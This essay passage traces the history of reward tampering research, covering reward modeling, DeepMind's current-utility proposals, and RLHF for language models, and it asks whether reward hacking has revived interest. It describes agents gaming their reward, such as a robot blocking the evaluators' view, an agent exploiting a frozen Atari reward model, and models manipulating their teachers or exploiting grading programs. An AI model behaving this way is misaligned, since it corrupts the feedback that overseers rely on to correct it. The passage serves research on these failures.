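The robot probably had no plan to deceive anyone. It only had to block the view by chance in a clip that evaluators then preferred. The reward model would have scored similar clips higher, and training would have made the behavior more common. Training therefore favors corrupting the evidence even if the agent doesn't understand that it is doing so. As with the VRL agent without its constraint, treating feedback as evidence does not protect the feedback from corruption if the agent still maximizes the value estimated from it.

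Reward modeling relies mainly on continuing feedback to keep agents from exploiting errors in the reward model. People who keep comparing clips of the agent's behavior can mark down a trick if they can see it. When researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Continuing feedback can correct a scoring rule's mistakes, but it also lets the agent's behavior influence what the rule learns. An agent could then change the rule by manipulating its teachers, which is impossible when the rule is fixed.

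Leike and colleagues wrote that the exploitation of flaws in the reward model was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They suggested evaluating plans with the current reward model to counter tampering, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* presents its design principles as a complement to reward modeling. The theorists at DeepMind thus intended the two ideas to work together. Reward modeling would supply the reward function, and evaluating plans with the current function would remove the motive to tamper with it. Practitioners adopted only reward modeling, which solved a problem they already had.

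### From robots to language models

OpenAI soon applied reward modeling to language models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a language model wrote several summaries of a text, and people compared them. A reward model learned from the comparisons and was then used to train the language model to write better summaries. The researchers put much of their effort into the quality of the comparisons, and hired a few contractors instead of using an online crowd. They kept the reward model fixed while training each summarizer, although the Atari experiments had shown the danger of this.

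Language models also moved practice further from the theorists' picture of an agent. Wyeth and Hutter note that the most advanced systems are now trained mainly by next-token prediction, in which a model learns to continue text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. A model trained this way learns most of what it knows before it receives any reward. It has no separate planner or place for a utility function, so Dewey's change of formula has no obvious counterpart.

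### Has reward hacking revived interest?

Language models can now find and exploit the programs that grade them, so the argument that agents are too weak to tamper no longer holds. This has revived some research interest in the proposals. Opryshko and colleagues cite reward hacking in language models as a motivation for their 2026 method, which implemented current-utility evaluation in small trained agents. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a "modular and user-specifiable utility function" may be desirable for alignment. Both projects are closer to basic research than to how laboratories train their products.

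Some of the people who worked on tampering now study reward hacking in language models directly. Leike and Jonathan Uesato, who helped develop decoupled approval, co-wrote the 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the wider harm that reward hacking does to a model's behavior.

Laboratory researchers mostly describe other kinds of countermeasures, namely filters that drop or penalize apparent cheating, inoculation prompting, and monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. These measures are added to existing training. They change which solutions the model learns from, how it interprets them, or how closely people watch it, but training still pushes the model toward a high score.

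Laboratories do not seem to be testing the older designs on language models, so a lack of opportunity may not be the only thing holding these designs back. It may be too early to expect such tests, since the opportunity is recent and the 2026 method requires a lot of computation even for small networks. A deeper obstacle is that nobody has shown how to make a language model compare its plans using a function its designers choose.
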